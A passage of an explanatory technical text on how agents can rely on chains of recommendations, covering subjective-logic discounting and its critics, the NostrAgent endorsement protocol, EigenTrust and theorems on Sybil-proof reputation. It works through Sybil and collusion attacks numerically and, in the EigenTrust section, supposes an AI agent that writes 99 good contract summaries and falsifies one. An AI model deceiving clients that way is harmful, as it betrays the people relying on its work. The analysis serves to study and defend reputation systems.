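A record of good recommendations can also mislead A. In a market where 90 per cent of agents are good, an agent that endorses everybody will be right in about 16 cases out of 18. That record produces the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) used above, although the endorsements contain no information. A should therefore compare B's success rate with the share of good agents in the market, or ask B about agents whose quality A already knows. If B endorses 18 of 20 known good agents and 4 of 20 known bad ones, A has rough estimates of p and q, although B might behave differently if it recognised the test.

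### Reports of reports

Suppose that B tells a fourth agent, D, whether it endorses C, and D then makes its own report to A. D has never seen C's work. It endorses C with probability p₂ if B did and q₂ if B didn't. Writing p₁ and q₁ for B's rates, D endorses a good agent with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)q₂

and a bad agent with probability

q₁p₂ + (1 − q₁)q₂.

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

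(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂).

So each agent's gap between its two endorsement rates is multiplied by the next agent's along the chain. If both agents have rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.49. D endorses 83 per cent of good agents and 34 per cent of bad ones, and an agent that D endorses is good with probability 0.249/0.487, or about 0.51. The table gives the results for longer chains with the same rates.

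| Reports in the chain | Gap | Probability that an endorsed agent is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

After ten reports, A knows hardly more than it did at the start. For the same gap, an endorsement is more convincing if the agent giving it rarely endorses bad agents. An agent that endorses 71 per cent of good agents and 1 per cent of bad ones also has a gap of 0.7, but its endorsement raises the probability to 0.97.

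The calculation assumes that each agent sees only the previous report. If D has worked with C itself, its report adds evidence. If D forwards B's signed message, then p₂ is 1 and q₂ is 0, so the gap stays at 0.7. Jøsang likewise prefers that Bob pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered instead of working out his own trust in Eric and reporting that. Alice would still need Bob's opinion of Claire, since she has no other way to judge whether Claire knows about mechanics.

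### Comparing B's standard with A's

Even an honest and careful adviser may mean something different by "good" than the agent receiving the advice. Dong and colleagues model this by giving each agent a trust policy, a list of conditions that another agent has to meet. In their example, Alice trusts any car mechanic with at least ten years' experience, and Carol requires fifteen. If Carol trusts Bob as a mechanic, Alice can trust him too, because anyone who meets Carol's condition also meets Alice's. But Carol can't conclude from Alice's trust that Bob meets her own condition, since he might have only twelve years' experience.

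Trust can therefore pass along a chain only if the standards stay the same or become looser with each step towards the relying agent. David, who requires five years, can rely on Alice, who can rely on Carol. Distrust passes in the opposite direction, so a mechanic who fails to satisfy Alice can't satisfy Carol either. A therefore learns most when a demanding agent approves or an undemanding one rejects.

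Dong and colleagues then use a formal logic of belief to find out what A needs to know when it has only B's messages to go on. They arrive at five conditions:

1. A knows that B trusts C.
2. A believes that B is honest.
3. A is willing to adopt B's beliefs.
4. A knows B's policy.
5. B's policy is at least as strict as A's.

The third condition covers competence, since A shouldn't adopt the beliefs of an honest agent that is often mistaken. The fourth is the most demanding, and the researchers expect objections to it. They reply that people do ask why a friend thinks a mechanic is good to learn the friend's standards, and that buyers read the comments in online reviews as well as the scores. If A already knows B well, it may be able to guess B's policy.

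They also object to expressing trust as a probability, arguing that B's number means something only to B and that A can misinterpret it without knowing the reasons behind it. In the earlier example, B doesn't mind if C leaves out the annexes, so B may count 36 of C's 38 jobs as successes. The discounting rule gives those successes less weight, but A still can't tell from the result that it would have counted some of them as failures. A could see this immediately by comparing the two policies, because only A's mentions annexes.

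A weakness of this analysis is that it treats trust as either present or absent, so it can't represent an adviser that applies a strict policy but makes a mistake in one case out of five. Many policies also can't be ranked by strictness. If B insists on speed and A on accuracy, neither policy is stricter. A needs to compare policies to find out whether B's recommendation is about the right thing, and needs the endorsement rates to find out how often B's recommendations are correct.

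### Does the chain cover the task?

Jøsang and Pope's requirement about purpose raises a practical question, because A's task is rarely identical to anything that B and C have done before. Lin and Dong divide tasks into characteristics. For devices these might be supplying a location or an image, and for agents they might be reading legal English or handling long documents. Let T_AB be the characteristics on which A trusts B's recommendations, T_BC those on which B trusts C's work, and N those of the new task. The strict version of their rule allows A to infer trust in C only if

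N ⊆ T_AB ∩ T_BC.

In words, the tasks already trusted at each link have to cover every characteristic of the new one. Suppose A trusts B's advice on legal English, indemnities and long documents, and B trusts C with legal English, indemnities and translation. Both links cover legal English and indemnities, so A can rely on the chain for a short contract that involves only those. It can't rely on it for a 300-page contract, because B has no experience of C with long documents. Nor can it use C for translation, since A doesn't trust B's advice on that. (Lin and Dong also have a looser version, in which different recommenders can cover different characteristics.)

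Jaggard, Syverson and Meadows (2024), in *A Logic of Sattestation*, build a similar restriction into a formal logic for web addresses. One site can vouch that another deserves a label such as "recipes" or the narrower "French recipes". A site trusted to vouch for a label may also vouch for narrower ones, but not broader ones. A relying party must separately grant the right to appoint others who may vouch for the label. The site that receives a label must also claim that label, or a narrower one, for itself, so a site that vouches carelessly can't give it a more specific description than it accepts.

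Jaggard and colleagues prove that whatever a party trusts under these rules either is one of its initial assumptions or follows from them through a chain of delegations. A could therefore trace a mistake back to the assumption that caused it. But the logic assumes that sites vouch only for what they believe, and it doesn't handle false beliefs, so it can show that B had the authority to vouch for C but not that B was right.

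The rule that trust in a broad task covers its parts is also unreliable when trust is based on averages. C might summarise 92 per cent of contracts correctly and still get nearly every shipping contract wrong, if shipping contracts are rare. The chain is formally valid because shipping contracts are contracts, but almost all the evidence for it comes from other types of contract. A could notice the problem only if B's record listed results by type of contract.

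### Muller's criticism of the discounting rule

In *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*, Muller and Schweitzer (2013) ask whether the discounting rule agrees with the probability theory that subjective logic relies on. They imagine a classroom game in which each student has a secret level of integrity. When a student recommends a classmate, this level is the probability that the student honestly reports their past results with that classmate. Otherwise the student makes up a report.

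Muller and Schweitzer prove that nobody can calculate the right conclusion from a recommendation without knowing the lying strategy, which is how dishonest recommenders choose their false reports. In most cases one also has to know how many dealings agents usually have with each other. For example, if agents have had only nine dealings with each other, a report of eight successes and two failures must be false, because it adds up to ten.

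The earlier figures show how much the lying strategy matters. B has given A 16 honest recommendations and 2 dishonest ones, and now reports 36 successes and 2 failures for C. Suppose that before the report A considers every success rate for C equally likely, and that false reports always cover the same number of jobs as true ones. In Muller and Schweitzer's model, A should then draw these conclusions:

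| What B does when it isn't honest | Probability that C does the next job well |
|---|---|
| Its invented report happens to match its real experience | 92.5% |
| It picks a score at random | 86% |
| It always sends this same favourable report | 55% |

The last figure is low because an honest agent would rarely have this exact score to report, while a dishonest one would report it every time. The discounting rule gives 84 per cent in all three cases, which is close to the figure for random scores but far too high for an agent that flatters everyone.

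Muller and Schweitzer also prove that the correct curve for C's success rate, given B's report, is a beta distribution only if B always lies or always tells the truth. A knows that the report is either honest or invented. If it is honest, C's success rate is probably close to 92 per cent, but if B picked the score at random, the rate could be anything. The correct curve therefore combines a narrow peak with a low, flat line. Subjective logic represents every opinion as a beta distribution, so its discounting rule conflicts with the representation it is based on.

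The difference matters most when A wants to avoid a disaster. If B picks false scores at random, the probability that C fails more than half its jobs is 7.5 per cent under the correct curve, but about 1.4 per cent under the beta distribution that corresponds to A's discounted opinion. A would underestimate the danger by a factor of about five, even though the average success rates, 86 and 84 per cent, are nearly the same.

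*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) identifies another inconsistency. The result depends on whether A discounts reports before or after combining them. Suppose B divides its report on C into two, each with 18 successes and 1 failure. If A discounts each report and then adds up the evidence, it gets the equivalent of about 10 successes instead of 6. With 38 reports of one job each, it gets about 26. B could therefore increase its influence by sending its evidence in smaller pieces. The paper's alternative applies the discount to the counts of successes and failures, so dividing a report makes no difference.

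Muller and Schweitzer propose their own fix, in which A would keep several weighted opinions instead of one. For example, A might give a weight of 85 per cent to the case where B's report is honest and 15 per cent to the case where B made it up. A would also have to state which lying strategy it assumes. This is more work than multiplying a few numbers, and A may have little evidence about how B lies, but others can at least challenge the assumption once it is stated.

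Muller (2013) develops these arguments in a doctoral thesis, *A Formal Analysis of Trust Operations*, and Jøsang was on the thesis committee. Jøsang doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but he had already conceded part of the point. In 2006 he wrote with Marsh and Pope that perhaps no single rule suits all situations. Jøsang and Marsh (2012) go further in *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, writing that all the mathematical rules proposed for trust transitivity "must be considered ad hoc" because nothing in the physical world determines the right one. This defends discounting as a convenient approximation, but it doesn't show that discounting is safe when advisers flatter or lie.

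The discounting rule has hardly changed. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives it in its original form, and *PaTAS* (2025) uses it to track trust through neural networks.

Better formulas may not remove the difficulty entirely. In *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling*, Muller considers systems that both pass opinions along chains and combine opinions from different sources. He sets a few natural conditions, such as that uncertainty is greatest when there is no evidence and never rises when evidence arrives. He then shows that no system meeting them can always match the beliefs of an agent that learns from what it observes. The proof uses a growing set of second-hand reports that cancel each other out, leaving the agent with its original beliefs although its uncertainty should have fallen. Muller also shows that some networks can magnify a tiny error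 in a model into an arbitrarily large one. This particular problem arises when A has to combine reports about C from several agents, so a single recommendation from B avoids it.

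## NostrAgent: combining endorsements over several paths

An agent with many contacts may hear about C from several of them. Two good reports should count for more than one, but only if they rest on separate experience. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, September 2026) describes a protocol whose formula for combining reports assumes they do. The protocol uses a single key per agent for identity, delegation, reputation and payment. It runs on Nostr, an open network in which programs send signed messages to servers called relays. A relay can store or lose a message, but it can't forge one without the sender's private key.

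### The endorsement message

If A is satisfied with B's contract summaries, A signs a message that names B, the ability, and A's confidence w, a number between 0 and 1. To change its confidence or revoke the endorsement, A publishes a new message that replaces the old one. Relays don't copy messages from each other, so A has to update each one separately. An agent that queries a relay that A hasn't updated will still see the old endorsement. A dishonest endorser could also leave different versions on different relays, and the protocol has no reliable way to detect this.

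Anybody can read the endorsements and recalculate a score from them. A competitor can also read them to find out which agents a company uses.

Larsen and Moghaddam allow only positive endorsements so that nobody can attack a rival's reputation with negative ones. But this also prevents honest warnings. Suppose three of C's twenty clients endorsed it and the other seventeen were unhappy. The seventeen can only stay silent, so C gets the same score as an agent with just three clients, all satisfied. A could learn from their silence if it knew that they had assessed C and declined to endorse it, but the protocol has no message for that.

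Hang, Wang and Singh (2008), in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*, argue that distrust should be passed on too, as it is under subjective logic's discounting rule. NostrAgent gives each link a single number that can't express distrust, so another endorsement can never lower C's score.

### From paths to a score

To score C, A's software searches the endorsements for paths that lead to C. It starts from trust roots that A's operator has chosen, and by default it follows paths of at most four links and ignores any path worth less than 0.01. A path's value is the product of its confidences, halved once for every link. The software combines the paths with the formula

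trust = 1 − ∏ₚ (1 − 0.5^|p| × Wₚ),

where the product runs over all paths p, |p| is the number of links in a path and Wₚ is the product of its confidences.

This formula, known as a noisy-OR, treats a path's value as the probability that the path alone establishes C's ability. If the paths are independent, the product is the probability that they all fail, and the formula gives the probability that at least one succeeds. For example, if A endorses two advisers with confidence 0.9 and each endorses C with 0.8, each path is worth 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18, and C scores 1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33.

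Larsen and Moghaddam found that searching for every path took about 3 milliseconds in a random network of 100 agents, but 2.4 seconds in one of 500.

### Twenty identities with one owner

Suppose A is the only root and endorses B with confidence 0.9, and B colludes with C. If B endorses C with full confidence, the path from A to B to C is worth 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

B can do much better by creating twenty identities. It endorses each with full confidence, and each of them endorses C with full confidence. Every path now has three links and is worth only 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125, but there are twenty of them:

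1 − (1 − 0.1125)²⁰ ≈ 0.91.

A has made only one endorsement, and B scores 0.45. C scores twice that, although all of C's support depends on A's trust in B.

Treating the paths as independent is a mistake, because all twenty fail if A is wrong about B. To allow for this, A can treat each link's halved confidence as the probability that the link is sound. The link from A to B is then sound with probability 0.45. If it is, the probability that at least one of the twenty routes from B to C is also sound is 0.997. C's score should therefore be about 0.45. Even that is too high, because the calculation treats B's twenty identities as separate judges.

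Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared links always push the score up. They give a limit for one case: if two two-link paths share a link, the formula overestimates by at most 1/16. To see why, let x be the halved confidence of the shared link, and y and z those of the other two. The formula gives xy + xz − x²yz, but the correct value is xy + xz − xyz. The difference is

x(1 − x)yz,

which is largest when all three are 0.5, and then equals 1/16.

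This limit doesn't cover B's attack. Two-link paths to the same agent can share a link only if they start from different roots, because two different paths from the same root have different agents in the middle. With B's twenty three-link paths, the overestimate is about 0.46, more than seven times the limit. Larsen and Moghaddam have not measured how large the bias is in realistic networks.

### What an identity costs

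NostrAgent's main defence against false identities is to make each one cost money, at an assumed price of 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin), which an identity pays when it uses a service. Twenty identities would cost B 20,000 satoshis, or $20 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000. In the paper's own test, a ring of twenty false identities reached a score of 0.998 for that price, and a ring of five reached 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis. The paper calls the scheme a deterrent and doesn't claim that it resists Sybil attacks.

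B can also make the attack cheaper by having its identities endorse each other as well as C. The search then also finds four-link paths, each passing through two of B's identities. Six identities give 6 three-link paths and 30 four-link paths, which together give C the same 0.91 for 6,000 satoshis. A single contract job could easily be worth more than that.

The formula also doesn't include the price. Anybody can create a Nostr key for free, and an endorsement from an identity that has never paid counts as much as any other. The price would protect A only if A's software ignored identities that can't show a payment and decided which services' payments count. Otherwise, B could set up a service and pay itself.

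### Good workers and good judges

NostrAgent treats functional trust as referral trust, because it gives each link one confidence value and has no separate rating for recommendations. When A endorses B's contract summaries, A therefore also gives weight to B's opinion of other agents that summarise contracts.

Naming the ability in each endorsement keeps B's skill at one kind of work from adding weight to its opinions about another, as long as the search uses only endorsements for the same ability. It doesn't help if B summarises contracts well but judges other contract summarisers poorly or dishonestly.

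As a result, A can't praise B's work without giving B influence over whom A hires later. B also gains influence over every agent that uses A as a root. A could state a lower confidence to limit this, but that would mislead anyone who wants to know whether B does good work. PGP avoids the problem by letting users accept a key without accepting its owner as an introducer.

NostrAgent could add a second confidence for recommendations and use it for every link except the last. If A gave B's recommendations a confidence of zero, B's twenty identities would not raise C's score. But the second confidence wouldn't correct the error in counting. If A gave B's recommendations 0.2, a direct endorsement by B would give C a score of 0.05, but twenty identities would still raise it to 0.40.

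### One source counted twice

The same error can happen without dishonesty. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, Alice asks her friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. They all say yes, but they have all read the same forecast, so she learns no more from all of them than from one.

Reports are independent if the observations behind them are independent. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* uses the definition from probability theory, in which learning one observation does not change the probability of the other. A single agent can therefore supply independent evidence, for example by testing C on different days. Two agents that never communicate can still supply dependent evidence if both rely on the same records.

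Hang and colleagues show how counting one witness's report several times inflates the evidence. In their example, a witness has had 50 good and 5 bad experiences with the target, and its report reaches the relying agent through three advisers, whose paths carry beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If the agent weights each copy of the report by its path's belief and adds the results, it gets 100 good and 10 bad experiences, twice as many as the witness had. Using only the most trusted path, it would get 40 and 4.

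Reports can also travel in a circle. Suppose A has had ten good jobs from C and tells B, which gives A's reports 80 per cent weight and so counts eight. B then tells A that it has evidence of eight good jobs. A also applies 80 per cent, adds 6.4 to its own ten, and tells B about 16.4. If they continue, A's total approaches

10 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 28,

although C has done only ten jobs.

NostrAgent's formula doesn't create such a circle, because it starts from published endorsements rather than other agents' calculated scores. But agents can choose the confidence of their endorsements however they like, so the circle returns if B endorses C because of C's high score and that score depends partly on A's endorsement.

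### Paths that share nothing

A can avoid counting a link twice by using only paths that share no link, called link-disjoint paths. Reiter and Stubblebine (1997), in *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems*, use a stricter rule for checking PGP keys, under which paths may not share an intermediate key either. They built a web service that finds such paths between two keys. The stricter rule is also better for agents, because two paths with no shared link can still both depend on B if they reach it from different roots and leave it through different false identities.

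Reiter and Stubblebine note that finding the largest set of such paths is NP-hard if paths may have four or more intermediate keys, which means that no known method stays fast in large networks. A fast method exists for paths with at most three intermediate keys, which is the most that NostrAgent's limit of four links allows.

In the example, all twenty paths go through B, so A may count only one. Reiter and Stubblebine also suggest asking how many intermediates somebody would have to remove to break every path. Here the answer is one, which should warn A that C's apparent popularity depends entirely on B. (A's link to B is a cut, and other protocols use cuts to limit what an attacker can gain.)

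The rule discards honest reports that happen to share an adviser. It also can't detect common control. If A has unknowingly endorsed two agents with the same operator, their paths to C may be completely separate. Reiter and Stubblebine give the example of two close friends and conclude that users have to remove such paths themselves.

### Counting each witness once

Another approach is to use only first-hand evidence and count each witness once, however many paths lead to it. Hang and colleagues choose the most trusted path to each witness, discount its report along that path, and add up the results. Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, also use the best path to each witness, but they average the reports. If s is the trust along the best path to a witness and c is the witness's trust in the target, their score is

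Σs²c / Σs,

with the sums taken over all witnesses.

The table applies several methods to B's attack. To make them comparable, it halves the confidence of every link, as NostrAgent does.

| Method | C's score with one identity | With twenty |
|---|---|---|
| NostrAgent's formula | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Same formula, but each link succeeds or fails only once | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Disjoint paths only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
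| Richters and Peixoto's average | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The average is safe here only because no honest witness disagrees. Suppose A also trusts a fourth agent, D, which has used C and rates it at 0.1. Without the halving, and with D's path as trusted as the others, C scores about 0.50 if B has one false identity and 0.86 if it has twenty. B can't raise C's score just by repeating the same endorsement, but it can use its false identities to outvote D. Hang and colleagues' method doesn't prevent this either, because each false identity can claim its own first-hand experience.

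A can limit the damage by grouping witnesses according to who introduced them. In *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*, Wang and Singh (2006) imagine 100 witnesses who each claim a million good experiences with the target. If a single liar introduced them all, A combines their reports and then discounts the total by its trust in the liar. If A's belief in the liar is 0.9, the combined reports count for no more than those of an honest agent with 46 good experiences. If 100 different agents had each introduced one witness, and A trusted them equally, the reports would count for 4,600 good experiences.

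This protection relies on the inconsistency in the discounting rule that *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* criticises. The paper's alternative discounts the counts themselves, which removes the inconsistency but also removes any limit on how much one liar can contribute. With a multiplier of 0.9, a liar that claims a million good jobs still adds 900,000 good jobs to the count.

### Adding or averaging

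Subjective logic has different rules for combining independent and dependent opinions. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (Jøsang, 2007) explains them with two sensors that watch the same process. If the sensors watch at different times, A should add their observations because they are independent. If they watch at the same time, A should average the observations, since the sensors may have recorded the same events slightly differently.

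Jøsang and colleagues also cover partial overlap. If a fraction λ of each agent's evidence is shared, A averages the shared parts and adds the rest. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the two counts of good jobs, the combined count is

(1 − λ)(r₁ + r₂) + λ(r₁ + r₂)/2.

The same formula applies to bad jobs. Suppose two advisers each leave A with the opinion of C from the earlier example, equivalent to 6 good jobs and a third of a bad one:

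| Shared evidence | Good jobs | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Half | 9 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| All | 6 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

If all the evidence is shared, the second report changes nothing, and neither would a twentieth.

In a larger network, reports may overlap because they pass through the same links. Jøsang and Bhuiyan's *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* requires each link to appear only once in the calculation. Suppose A trusts both B and D, both recommend C, and B also vouches for D. The path from A through B and D to C reuses the links from A to B and from D to C. A can drop B's opinion of D, or divide the evidence behind each reused link between the paths that use it. Jøsang and Bhuiyan tried both on one set of values. The best division gave no evidence to the path through both B and D, so dropping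 that path, the weakest, lost nothing in this case. In more complex networks, A may have to drop links that are more useful.

The restriction may be stricter than necessary. According to *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019), A may combine B's original opinion of C only once, but may use its own opinion of B to discount any number of reports. This holds if discounting only reduces the evidence in a report. Under the standard discounting rule, however, some of A's evidence about B ends up in A's opinion of C, so reusing A's opinion of B double-counts that evidence.

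All these rules require A to know how much the reports overlap, which Jøsang and colleagues admit is hard to find out. An endorsement in NostrAgent includes a confidence but not the jobs it is based on. If each endorser attached its signed receipts, A could recognise the same job in two reports and count it once. A would still need another way to tell whether twenty different receipts came from twenty real clients.

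## EigenTrust: one score computed from everyone's ratings

Under NostrAgent's formula, twenty false identities raised C's score from 0.11 to 0.91, because each one added another path to C. EigenTrust weights every rating by the rater's own score, so an identity that nobody rates has no influence. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where members ("peers") download files from each other. Some peers answered almost any request with a decoy, a file that was broken or didn't match its name.

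The algorithm combines everybody's experience into one score for each peer, the same for everyone who looks it up. It assumes that peers who provide good files are also likely to report honestly on others, so, like NostrAgent, it treats functional trust as referral trust.

### From ratings to shares

Each agent first rates the others from its own experience, subtracting the number of bad results from the number of good ones. Suppose A has given B 100 jobs, of which 90 went well and 10 badly. It has given C 20 jobs, and all went well. A's rating is 80 for B and 20 for C.

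A then turns these ratings into shares that add up to 1. Writing s_ij for agent i's rating of agent j, the share is

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σₖ max(s_ik, 0).

B gets 0.8 and C gets 0.2. This step, called normalisation, gives every agent exactly one unit to distribute, so malicious agents can't give each other enormous ratings.

Normalisation also loses information. Kamvar and colleagues point out that an agent with a bad record gets a share of zero, the same as an agent the rater has never used. The shares are also relative. They would be the same if A's ratings had been 8 and 2 instead of 80 and 20, so they don't show how much experience A has or whether either agent is any good. C has never failed A, yet its share is a quarter of B's because A has used it less.

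### Averaging until the scores settle

A knows only the agents it has worked with. To learn about others, it can ask those agents for their shares and weight each answer by A's own share for the agent that gave it. It can then ask the agents that those agents have worked with, and so on. After enough rounds, the result no longer depends on who started asking, provided the ratings connect the whole network. The scores are then the principal eigenvector of the table of shares, which gives the algorithm its name.

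The full algorithm adds pre-trusted peers, which the network's designers have reason to trust from the start. In each round, every agent passes on most of its score according to its shares, and a fraction a of the total goes to the pre-trusted peers:

new t_j = (1 − a) Σᵢ c_ij t_i + a p_j.

Here t_j is agent j's score and p_j is its share of the pre-trusted fraction. The p values add up to 1, and p_j is zero for any agent that isn't pre-trusted. The calculation also starts from the pre-trusted agents, and an agent that has given no positive ratings passes its score to them.

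Suppose A is the only pre-trusted agent and a is 0.2. A's shares are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, as above. B gives A and C 0.5 each, and C gives A its whole unit. In each round, the new scores are

- A: 0.8 × (0.5 t_B + t_C) + 0.2
- B: 0.8 × 0.8 t_A
- C: 0.8 × (0.2 t_A + 0.5 t_B)

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
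| 3 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Final | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

An agent's score is also the fraction of time that someone walking randomly from agent to agent would spend at that agent. At each step, the walker returns to A with probability 0.2. Otherwise, they move to one of the agents that the current agent has rated, with probabilities equal to the current agent's shares. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, uses the same idea with links instead of ratings.

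In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores converged in fewer than ten rounds. File-sharing networks had no central server to run the calculation, and a peer that calculated its own score could lie about it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have several other peers calculate each score and settle any disagreement by majority vote. A hash function assigns these peers, so a peer can't choose who calculates its score.

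### How well it worked in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. They added malicious peers, which made up as much as 70 per cent of the network. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time, while malicious peers always sent bad files. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected peers so that they would receive many requests.

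Each downloader chose among the peers that offered a file, with probabilities proportional to their scores. It reserved a 10 per cent chance for peers with a score of zero, because newcomers could otherwise never earn a reputation. In a separate test, downloaders always chose the peer with the highest score, and one peer received nearly all the requests it could answer.

In one experiment, the malicious peers knew each other and gave all their ratings to one another. When they made up 40 per cent of the network, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad if peers chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, the figure was about 10 per cent, and most of that came from good peers' mistakes. The experiment assumed that the scores were calculated correctly, but a malicious group with more than 40 per cent of the peers could also corrupt the majority votes.

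These attackers were easy to isolate because they never did anything to earn an honest peer's rating. Others did more damage:

- Twenty malicious peers among 53 good ones sent some good files to earn ratings. They did the most harm when half their files were good, and 28 per cent of all downloads were then bad.
- Some malicious peers acted as spies. They sent only good files, and gave all their ratings to partners that sent only bad ones. For 500 good uploads, the group got about 5,000 bad files into circulation, compared with about 2,500 for the same effort when each peer mixed good and bad files.

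The spies succeed because they violate the algorithm's main assumption, that peers who provide good service also rate others honestly. The spies rate dishonestly, but their service is excellent, so it never gives honest peers a reason to rate them lower.

Kamvar and colleagues also discuss two attacks without simulating them. In the first, a peer might send a virus once in every hundred uploads, which they admit EigenTrust doesn't address. An AI agent could similarly write 99 good contract summaries and falsify one for a very large contract. The second is a Sybil attack on the 10 per cent of downloads reserved for unknown peers. An attacker could fill the pool of unknown peers with thousands of new identities, discard each after one bad upload, and leave honest newcomers with almost no chance of being chosen.

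The EigenTrust paper's remedy is to make new identities harder to create, for example by requiring newcomers to read distorted text in an image. This test would not suit AI agents, because current models can read such text, and a test that did keep out programs would also keep out every legitimate agent.

### One extra identity

C can improve its position in the three-agent example without doing more work. It creates one extra identity and gives that identity its whole unit instead of giving it to A. The new identity gives its own whole unit back to C. A and B rate as before. The table also shows the result when a is 0.5.

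| | A | B | C | Extra identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, before | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | – |
| a = 0.2, after | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| a = 0.5, before | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 | – |
| a = 0.5, after | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

With a at 0.2, C rises from last place to first. Even the extra identity, which has never done a job, ranks above B.

The walker explains why. Once they reach C, they can go only to the extra identity and back, until they happen to return to A. Each visit to C therefore leads to another with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so one arrival produces on average

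1 / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8

visits. The amount of score that C receives from A and B in each round actually falls from 0.20 to 0.11, because C no longer passes anything back to them. But C keeps what it gets for longer, and 0.11 × 2.8 is about 0.31.

More false identities wouldn't help C. If C divided its unit among twenty of them and each returned everything to C, C's score would still be 0.31, and C and its identities would still have 0.56 between them. EigenTrust resists false identities much better than NostrAgent does, but one is enough to change the ranking.

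Raising a limits the attack. At a = 0.5, each arrival leads to only 1.3 visits and C stays in third place. But half of the score then returns to A in every round, so the result depends mostly on A's own ratings and those of its closest contacts. Without any pre-trusted peer, the walker would never leave C and its extra identity, and A and B would end up with scores of zero.

### Why equal treatment allows Sybil attacks

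Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give the definitions behind this result. A reputation function takes a fixed network of ratings and gives every identity a score. It is symmetric if it ignores names, so that swapping two agents' positions in the network also swaps their scores. An attacker can create identities and choose all the ratings they give. It can also divide the ratings it receives from other agents among its identities, but can't increase the total of those ratings.

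In the ranking version of the theorem, a function is Sybil-proof if none of the attacker's identities can match or overtake an agent that ranked above the attacker before the attack. A function that gives everyone the same score meets this definition but is useless, so the theorem covers only functions that rank some agents above others.

If a symmetric function ranks A above C in a network of A, B and C, then C can catch up by creating fake identities. C creates three, A′, B′ and C′, which rate each other exactly as A, B and C do. The network now has two identical halves, and swapping them leaves it unchanged, so a symmetric function must give A and A′ the same score. C controls A′, so it now has an identity that scores as high as A. The argument applies to any formula that considers only who rates whom. Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem, that for every symmetric function there is a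 network in which a single extra identity is enough to defeat it.

Pre-trusted peers break the symmetry. EigenTrust treats A differently from A′ because the designers chose A by name, and the copied half gets a score of zero because nobody outside it rates its members. The theorem covers only symmetric functions, so it doesn't apply to EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers. C's attack with one false identity still succeeds, because A and B really do rate C and the false identity only has to keep the score they supply in circulation.

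Some asymmetric functions resist such attacks. Loiseau lists PathRank, which rates an agent by the best path to it from a chosen starting point. If the starting point is A and a path is worth the product of its shares, A's direct link to C is worth 0.2 and the path through B is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so C scores 0.4. An extra identity can't give C a better path. C could withdraw its ratings to lower the scores of agents whose best path goes through C, but those agents already rank no higher than C. In EigenTrust, by contrast, C lowered the scores of A and B when it stopped rating A. PathRank's disadvantage is that ten good reports count for no more than the best one.

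### Five requirements that conflict

Reasonable requirements can also conflict when everybody is honest. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, consider a network in which some agents have voted for or against an item and others want advice about it. The item could be C, for instance, and A could want to know whether to hire it. The system looks at which agents A trusts, which agents they trust and so on, and then recommends yes, no or neither. Andersen and colleagues define five requirements:

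- Symmetry: agents' names make no difference, and reversing every vote reverses the recommendation.
- Positive response: if A's recommendation is neutral or yes, and A adds a link to a new agent that votes yes, the recommendation is yes.
- Independence of irrelevant stuff: A's recommendation doesn't depend on agents that A can't reach through trust links. If an agent has voted, the system uses its vote and ignores whom it trusts.
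- Neighbourhood consensus: suppose an agent hasn't voted, all the agents it trusts vote yes, and they have no links with anyone else. If that agent now votes yes itself, nobody else's recommendation changes.
- Transitivity: if A trusts group X more than group Y, and Y more than group Z, it trusts X more than Z. "A trusts X more than Y" means that A's recommendation is yes when X votes yes, Y votes no and nobody else votes.

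This kind of transitivity is about comparisons, like the rule that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk. It doesn't mean that A may trust C because A trusts B and B trusts C.

Andersen and colleagues prove that no system can meet all five requirements, although some system meets any four. Their proof uses a single network. A trusts nine agents directly, of whom four belong to X, three to Y and two to Z. Each agent in Y also trusts one further member of Z, so Z has five members in all. Nobody else has any links. The first four requirements then force these recommendations:

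| Votes yes | Votes no | Count | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 4 to 3 | Yes |
| Y | Z | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| X | Z | 4 to 5 | No |

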